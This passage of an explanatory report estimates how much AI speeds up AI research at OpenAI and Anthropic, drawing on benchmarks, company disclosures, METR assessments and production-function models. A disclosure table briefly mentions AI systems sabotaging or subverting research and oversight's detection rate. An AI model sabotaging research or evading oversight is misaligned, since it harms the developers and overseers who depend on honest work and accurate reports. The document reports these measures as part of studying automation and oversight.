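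AI may be better at some kinds of research judgement than these cases suggest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, and in some cases did better than human experts. Choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, but laboratories have to make such choices when chips are scarce.

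Benchmarks allow more direct comparisons between AI and people. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same research engineering problems and the same amount of time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents used models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Comparisons like this have to state their time budget, because the time allowed affected who scored higher.

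METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Becker points out that humans work without AI in these tests and agents work without human help, so the results don't measure how much faster a person works with an agent. Automatic grading can also accept work that would be hard for others to build on. He suggests, as an illustration, that a one-hour horizon might shrink to 30 minutes if the work also had to be easy to build on.

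According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, most current benchmarks test software engineering and don't measure how researchers come up with ideas and choose between them. The paper proposes that AI companies run randomised comparisons on their own research, but acknowledges that these take much more effort than surveys or benchmarks. A useful trial would have to follow a research question until experts accept an answer, and count the time people spend directing the AI and checking its work.

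### Errors to check for

Anyone using a published speed-up in an estimate of development time should check for these errors:

- **Self-report.** Find out whether anyone timed the work or whether people guessed. If only guesses are available, repeat the estimate with a much smaller speed-up and see whether the conclusion survives.
- **Chosen tasks.** Ask who picked the tasks, and whether participants could leave some out. Tasks picked because AI does them well make the speed-up look too large, while a trial that loses those tasks makes it look too small.
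- **Old models.** Go by the date of the tools, not the date of publication. An old result may be too low for today's models, but extrapolating from benchmark scores is no substitute for a new measurement.
- **Code volume taken for progress.** Look for an outcome that matters to the laboratory, such as an experimental result that other researchers accept or a method that reaches the same capability with less compute. If a study counts only lines, commits or pull requests, use it to estimate coding output and nothing further along.

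## Reading the AI companies' own figures on automated research

Outside trials have barely covered the researchers who build frontier models. The companies' own records do cover them, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published much more from those records than before. But the companies choose what to count, and their figures can seem to contradict one another. The published figures for Anthropic alone include a training program that runs 52 times faster, staff who believe they are 12 times as productive, eight times as much code, and models improving 1.9 times as fast. Only the last comes close to measuring a project speed-up.

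### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The ratio measures how long agents run, not what they accomplish. An agent that takes ten minutes to fix an error that would have taken a person a day barely adds to the count, while one that works all night on a useless idea adds more than a workday. The human side of the ratio includes managers and infrastructure staff, because OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher.

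The median researcher's use of agents, measured by cost, was also rising steeply from late July, according to OpenAI's chart. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the August ratio covers only their first few weeks with a new model.

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If they all ran around the clock, they would complete 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day, or about 17 for each of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed at the end of September. That is more than five times OpenAI's ratio, even though Anthropic's figure includes every employee. The two companies may define a running agent differently, so the gap is poor evidence that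 Anthropic uses agents more.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and in August 2026 reached its highest level in data going back to January 2025. But OpenAI's available compute also grew significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The count also treats a ten-minute test the same as a week-long run on 1,000 chips, and it doesn't show how many experiments were informative. Comparing teams whose chip allocation stayed the same would help separate the effect of agents from the effect of compute.

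OpenAI sorted its agents' text by research phase. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share. But token counts give more weight to work with long outputs. A program can take tens of thousands of tokens, while advice on which of two designs to train might take a few hundred but affect far more chip time.

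The growth in technical help seems to have changed how staff work. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took over the questions. This is probably better evidence of saved time than the token counts, since colleagues no longer have to answer those questions.

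### The "automated research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). The definition sets no minimum success rate and doesn't require the system to work alone. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

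OpenAI also published data on how much direction its agents need. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers, and the company grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group. The data exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome, and a one-line correction counts as an intervention just as an hour of help does.

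In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data less optimistically, concluding that the length of task agents can complete reliably had stayed flat. Both readings could fit the same results. Suppose success rises from 82% to 88% on tasks of 1 to 4 hours, and from 60% to 70% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Agents have improved in both groups, but anyone who requires 80% success would put the limit at 4 hours both times. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold success rates down.

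These data only weakly support the claim about a research intern. They end in July, and the intervention rate is for tasks that take hours, while the definition includes tasks that take days. An estimator can reasonably assume that OpenAI's agents do a lot of well-defined work, but not that they do several days of it without help.

### Who writes the code at Anthropic and Google

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder reports that the share is over 90% if the count includes scripts, which are small programs often written for a single use.

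*Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a Google figure that AI generated 50% of the company's new code by early 2026. That figure covers all of Google, including products that have little to do with training models, so the gap between it and Anthropic's figure doesn't show that Google's AI researchers use AI less.

Claude can write a high share of the code without saving engineers much time. Suppose an engineer writes 200 lines a day, as before, and Claude adds 800 lines of extra tests. Claude now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer has saved no time. The share also leaves out the time people spend giving instructions and reviewing the result. Because the share is already so high and can't exceed 100%, it can't show much further progress.

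### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more kinds of work. It uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

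By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. It had led 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June and 22% in July, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

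Claude rated its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic compared its ratings with those of staff. The two matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Globaia reports that two employees who rated the same task matched only 35% of the time. Claude therefore agreed with staff at least as often as staff agreed with each other, but people clearly find the levels hard to tell apart.

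That uncertainty matters because much of the work is just below the level that counts as leading. If about 64% of the work is at level 3 and a more generous rater moved a quarter of that to level 4, Claude's share would rise from 26% to 42%. A stricter rater could just as easily lower it. The increase since March is harder to attribute to a generous rater, because one that is always too generous would have raised the earlier figures too.

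The index can also miss work that leaves few records, such as thinking about a problem or discussing it in person. Its task list comes from a single month, so it may be less accurate for earlier months if staff were doing different work then. Like Epoch AI's own ratings, it doesn't measure hours saved.

### A training program that runs 52 times faster

Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up a program that trains an AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and a newer model has since made it about 52 times faster. The test measures running time, so its results don't depend on anyone's opinion, as a staff survey's do.

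The score measures the speed of the program, not the task speed-up for the person who would otherwise have improved it. It also depends on how inefficient the original program was, and a frontier company's main training software has much less room for improvement. If a training run has a utilisation of 35%, perfect use of the chips would make it at most 2.9 times faster, unless the new program also did less arithmetic or used lower-precision numbers. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude has become better at optimising code, but not that it could shorten a frontier training run by the same factor.

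### Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

Anthropic also estimates how fast its models are improving, which is closer to what a project planner needs to know. It publishes these estimates in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. It did estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the factor at about 1.7.

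On 5 November 2026, METR published a separate assessment after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

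Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mainly through its help to researchers, but called that share very uncertain.

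These estimates are more consistent with the Opus 5.5 system card than they first appear. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates 1.7 from the same figures, according to Globaia. Both numbers are slightly below a doubling, but METR's range includes a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

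The benchmark trend also depends on which companies are included, since adding models from other companies lowers the factor from 1.9 to 1.4. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since been catching up, but it may be too low if the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to these benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is also cautious because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

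METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access to their models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

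For planners, the best single estimate available is a doubled pace at Anthropic, and a sensible low case is 1.3 times the original pace. Neither figure applies directly to another company.

### How all these figures can be true

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the benchmark trend shows. In a poll that The Decoder describes, the median answer was that Claude made people 4 times as productive, which Anthropic considered a little high. By October, users of its most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal Slack polls and were describing individual gains rather than the company's.

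METR (2026) had already found, in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

The growth in code is easier to reconcile with the benchmark trend. Anthropic says that its eightfold increase in lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated the size of the real gain, using a standard economic formula:

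gain in researcher productivity = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code output gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. These calculations assume that AI helps only with code, which could make them too low. But they also treat each line of new code as equivalent to a line of old code. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in output is fourfold and the overall gain is only 2.

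Research also needs chips, so a company's progress will usually speed up less than its researchers do. Suppose the same kind of formula applied to research as a whole, with a weight of 60% for labour and 40% for compute. A 2.8-fold gain in labour would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.9, if compute kept growing at its old rate. Nobody has measured the 60%, which is chosen here to show that the figures can be consistent. OpenAI expects its overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because the hardest work to automate takes up more of researchers' time and limited compute can also slow them down.

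Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. The newest models in METR's data finished training between July and October 2026, so much of the research behind them must have taken place earlier, when staff had less capable assistants. If the tools staff were praising in October do speed up research, the full effect will appear only in later models.

### Which standard metrics the companies report

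CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) said that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose more, and both use classifications that Epoch AI proposed partly to give developers a common vocabulary. But their results still can't be compared, because OpenAI sorted tokens by Epoch AI's phases of research, while Anthropic rated tasks by Epoch AI's automation levels.

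*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics that companies could report. The table compares them with what OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by early November 2026 in their September reports, their system cards and Anthropic's prospectus.

| Proposed metric | What the companies disclose |
|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | Both report benchmark results |
| 2. People, AI, and people with AI compared on the same tasks | Neither reports this for its own research |
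| 3. How often oversight catches an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | No detection rate in the September reports |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Both report results |
| 5. Yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability | Neither |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Anthropic, in surveys and polls |
| 7. AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, indirectly, through the small share of tokens for planning |
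| 8. How researchers divide their time | Neither |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by amount of human review | Neither |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Partly: OpenAI publishes incident reports, and Anthropic reports how many actions it blocks |
| 11. Number of researchers and how their performance varies | Anthropic gives total employees only |
| 12. Division of compute between activities | Partly: Anthropic gives the safety share for one week |
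| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Neither gives a clean figure |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | No full list |

Even disclosures that match a metric can lack detail. Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July, and 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached any conclusions.

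Some of the metrics are also hard to interpret. A shrinking research staff could be a sign of automation, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that people may become more valuable while AI still depends on them for direction. Headcount alone would not have shown the automation at Anthropic, where total staff grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026 while Claude came to lead a quarter of the company's research work.

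The paper recommends that governments consider confidential reporting for sensitive metrics, such as AI's role in important decisions and the division of compute. It identifies fewer obstacles to publishing the fifth metric, compute efficiency, which would be the most useful one for estimating costs. If the compute a company needs to reach the same capability has been falling by half each year and starts falling by three-quarters, an estimator can use the new rate directly to calculate chip-hours. Accurate figures might require training extra models that the company would never release, and the change could still come from better data or larger scale as well as from AI.

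## Working out how much task speed-ups shorten a project

Even if staff at Anthropic are right that Claude makes them many times more productive, their projects will speed up by less, because they include work that AI doesn't speed up. How much sooner a project finishes depends on how much of the schedule that work takes and whether researchers can use the time they save to reduce it.

### Amdahl's law

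Suppose AI helps with a share p of a project's time and makes that part go s times faster. If the project used to take time T, the unassisted part still takes (1 − p)T, and the assisted part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the project speed-up, and T cancels out:

project speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the argument in 1967 about machines that divide a program among several processors.

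In a 12-month project where AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, p is 0.6 and s is 10. The assisted work shrinks from 7.2 months to 0.7, and the other 4.8 months are unchanged. The project therefore takes about 5.5 months, which is a speed-up of 2.2. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 4.8 months, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5. The table gives the length of the same project, in months, for other values of p and s.

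| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 4 times | 10 times | 50 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Once AI makes tasks about ten times faster, the share of the work it covers matters more than further speed-ups. In the 60% row, raising the speed-up from 10 to 50 times saves less than three weeks. Extending a tenfold speed-up from 60% to 80% of the work saves more than two months.

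AI also changes which steps take up most of the project's time. The unassisted steps took 40% of the original schedule, but they take 87% of the shorter one. Doubling the speed-up on the assisted steps from 10 to 20 times would save only another 11 days, whereas halving the time spent on the unassisted steps would save 2.4 months.

When AI speeds up different tasks by different amounts, each task gets its own term in the formula. Suppose coding takes half of a project's original time and AI makes it 8 times faster, analysis takes 20% and becomes 1.5 times faster, and waiting for chips takes the other 30% and gets no faster. The project speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5/8 + 0.2/1.5 + 0.3), or about 2.

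The share p has to be a share of the critical path, not of staff hours. In the invented 52-week schedule, pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning took 23 weeks. If AI halved the time for every other step, including data preparation, the model would be ready in 37.5 weeks, a speed-up of 1.4. Even if those steps took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.3.

The share used in Amdahl's law must also be the task's share of working time before AI. Researchers who now code twice as fast and spend 43% of their time coding would have spent 60% of it coding before AI. Putting 43% into Amdahl's law gives a project speed-up of 1.27, but the correct figure is 1.43. When only the current share q is known, the project speed-up so far is (1 − q) + q × s, where s is the task speed-up.

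### When people reorganise the work

A project can speed up by more than Amdahl's law allows, because the law assumes that people keep doing the same work, and in practice they change how much of each task they do. If code becomes faster to write, for instance, a team can write programs that watch each experiment and stop it as soon as it is clearly failing. Suppose the 4.8 unassisted months in the example were all spent waiting for experiments, and half a month of extra work on such programs halves the wait. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 3.6 months, which is a speed-up of 3.3, compared with the maximum of 2.5 under Amdahl's law.

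The law can also overestimate the speed-up, because faster work in one place can create more work elsewhere. At the customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer ended up with about twice as many code changes to review. If extra code added 1.5 months of reviewing to the 4.8 months of unassisted work, the project would take 7 months and the speed-up would be only 1.7.

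Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a more general kind of reorganisation. AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest, so as AI takes over more tasks, researchers concentrate on the remaining ones. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed:

maximum output = output of people alone × (1 ÷ (1 − p))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here p is the share of tasks that AI can do, weighted by how long they take people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), measures how easily doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another. If σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and the maximum is the same as in Amdahl's law, which is 2.5 when AI can do 60% of the tasks. For that same share, the maximum rises to about 10 when σ is 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main calculation, and to about 220 when σ is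 0.83, the top of the paper's range.

Those large numbers should be read with caution, because the 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, not from data on AI laboratories. Output also approaches the maximum only when AI labour is extremely abundant. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, output would be 5.9 times what people could produce alone. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that experiments need.

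### Adding compute as a second input

Economists often describe output from two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it can be written:

Y = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

- Y is research output per month.
- K is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, from people and AI together.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and labour has the remaining weight.
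- σ is now the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

Y, K and L are multiples of their starting levels, so all three begin at 1.

If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher, where σ is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements. Extra researchers soon run short of compute, so output has a ceiling however many are added. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding labour alone can keep raising output. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes Y = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which also has no ceiling. The example in the previous section, with weights of 60% for labour and 40% for compute, used this formula.

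Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed and labour grows tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times its original level. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 1/2, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times its original level. A project that needs a fixed amount of research output would therefore run 1.8 times as fast at the lower elasticity and 4.3 times as fast at the higher one.

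Amdahl's law also gives 1.8 when AI makes half of a project ten times faster, because at an elasticity of 0.5 the formula adds the time labour takes to the time the chips take. The next table shows research output for larger increases in labour, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Elasticity | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 900 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
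| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | None |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 240 | None |

The elasticity makes little difference when labour doubles, but a very large difference when it increases a hundredfold. An estimate of what today's assistants save can therefore be fairly accurate even if the elasticity is unknown, but a forecast about fully automated research can't be.

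AI labour also needs chips of its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be substantial. If a company moved 10% of its experiment chips to agents and gained ten times the labour, output would be 1.65 instead of 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5, and 4.2 instead of 4.3 at an elasticity of 2.

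### What company data show about the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected figures on staff numbers, pay, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then measured how much compute per employee increased as pay rose relative to the price of compute.

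Whitfill and Wu's main calculation gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute for each other. But researchers may need larger experiments as frontier models grow, so they repeated the calculation, replacing a company's raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

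The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, pay stays the same, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. This large shift towards the cheaper input suggests that compute can easily replace labour. But suppose frontier training runs have also become six times as large. Each researcher can still run only as many frontier-scale experiments as before, and each experiment now costs three times as much. The company kept paying for them despite the higher price, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them.

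The estimate near zero could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu warn. They had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments at each company almost constant in the data.

The one-third ratio also conflicts with an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final runs took 10%. An error in the ratio would affect the two elasticities only if the factor it was wrong by changed over time.

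The elasticity estimate of 2.58 is uncertain too. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. An elasticity of 0.89 would make labour and compute weak complements instead of substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The staff numbers also include people outside research, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

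No later estimate seems to have replaced these. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive and listed no others. In October, Tadepalli cited the same estimates and took a working value from economic models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also consider experiments the best way to improve the evidence.

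A survey about doubling labour would probably not settle the question, even if the managers judged well, because doubling labour raises output by a similar amount, a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, at every elasticity from 0.5 to 2 (see the table above). A useful trial would need a much larger change, such as ten times the AI labour with the same chips for experiments.

METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't show which elasticity is right either. Its figures imply that AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With equal weights and no other changes, that would take 9 times the research labour at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.2 times at 1, or 2.8 times at 2. Estimates of the productivity gain at Anthropic range from about 2 to 12 times, so any of these elasticities is possible. The check is also rough, because METR measured the overall improvement in models, which depends partly on growth in training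 compute.

### Five researchers on a 900-fold increase in labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that research labour had suddenly become abundant. Each employee is replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

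The interviewers asked how much faster one of the researcher's own past projects would have gone, and how long several years' worth of ordinary AI progress would take. The table shows the answers converted to speed-ups.

| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for 3 years' worth of progress, 3 for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
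| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 years' worth |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as speed-ups of 2 to 20 times, with high uncertainty. Even the top of that range is far below the 900-fold increase in labour. In the production function with equal weights, speed-ups of 2 and 20 from that increase correspond to elasticities of about 0.5 and 0.93. Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of 2.58 would imply a speed-up of about 300, far more than any of the five expected. The conversion ignores the effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work, so the true elasticities behind these estimates could be somewhat higher.

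Most of the five thought the main limit would be the time it takes to run experiments. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Another mentioned fields such as robotics, where progress depends on data from the physical world that is slow to collect. A third worried that so many workers might create work for one another, for example by having to review each other's code.

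The researchers disagreed about whether the gains would last. One expected improvements to become harder to find once the company had made the easy ones, unless compute also grew. Another thought the next 3 to 10 years would probably bring a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This researcher thought abundant labour would bring it much sooner.

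These are informed guesses about an extreme scenario from a very small group. Forethought found the interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place before the current generation of coding agents. The answers are most useful for understanding which assumptions lead to a speed-up of 2 rather than 20.

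### Whether researchers can get more from the same chips

The main disagreement is about how much abundant labour could reduce the need for experiment compute. A large training run is the hardest step to speed up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of models can start such a run only after the previous generation's run has finished, a company can produce at most four generations a year. Faster researchers could still make each generation a bigger improvement within that limit.

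Some experiments also have to be large. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the idea only on small models could have rejected it. Another interviewee thought skilled people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

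Epoch AI has made a related argument based on evidence from other industries, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and disputes. One study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research worked the same way, with equal weights on labour and capital, even unlimited labour could make it only about five times faster.

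Researchers already learn a lot from small experiments. The K2 Team may have chosen its batch size based on 54 small runs. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time usually limits experiments of this size, so faster coding would allow many more of them. The savings on large runs would be smaller, because teams usually find most bugs at small scale first.

Choosing experiments better could also save compute. One interviewee thought that a few experiments probably produce most of the value. If a tenth of a laboratory's experiments produced half of its useful results, a team that identified them in advance and ran only those would get five times as many useful results per chip-hour. Nobody can identify them perfectly, but AI systems have sometimes beaten human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would work better.

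Fewer bugs would help too, especially if bugs include experiments designed to answer the wrong question. Some improvements need few experiments. The interviewees mentioned better prompts, better software around a model, and fine-tuning for particular jobs. Developers may sometimes be able to avoid even the three-month run. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or finding methods that need less training to reach a given capability, though they say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

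Forethought's research note argues that estimates from manufacturing make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. Most of these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they describe the short run, before companies have reorganised around the new mix. They also cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them better. In a survey that the note cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

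Forethought also disputes that research depends on frontier-scale experiments. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments of that size. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it has. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but a weaker one against a moderate limit, because research staff grew rapidly over the same period and could have partly made up for the reduced number of experiments.

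Forethought concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling on research speed at 32 times or higher. It reaches this range partly by judging a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and ruling out the elasticities that would produce one. Someone who thinks the maximum could well be 5 therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion. Chan and colleagues, who include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on experiment compute mixed and say that settling the question will take more data.

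Forethought's interviewees also estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go with each of three improvements:

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than for bugs | More than for bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively speeds things up" |
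| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

These guesses can be applied to the 12-month example if the 4.8 unassisted months are all experiment time and the three gains multiply. Researcher 5's lower figures cut the 4.8 months to 3.6, which shortens the whole project to 4.3 months and raises its speed-up from 2.2 to 2.8. Researcher 1's figures raise the speed-up to 3.2. Researcher 3's lower figures cut the experiments to about four days and raise the speed-up to 14.

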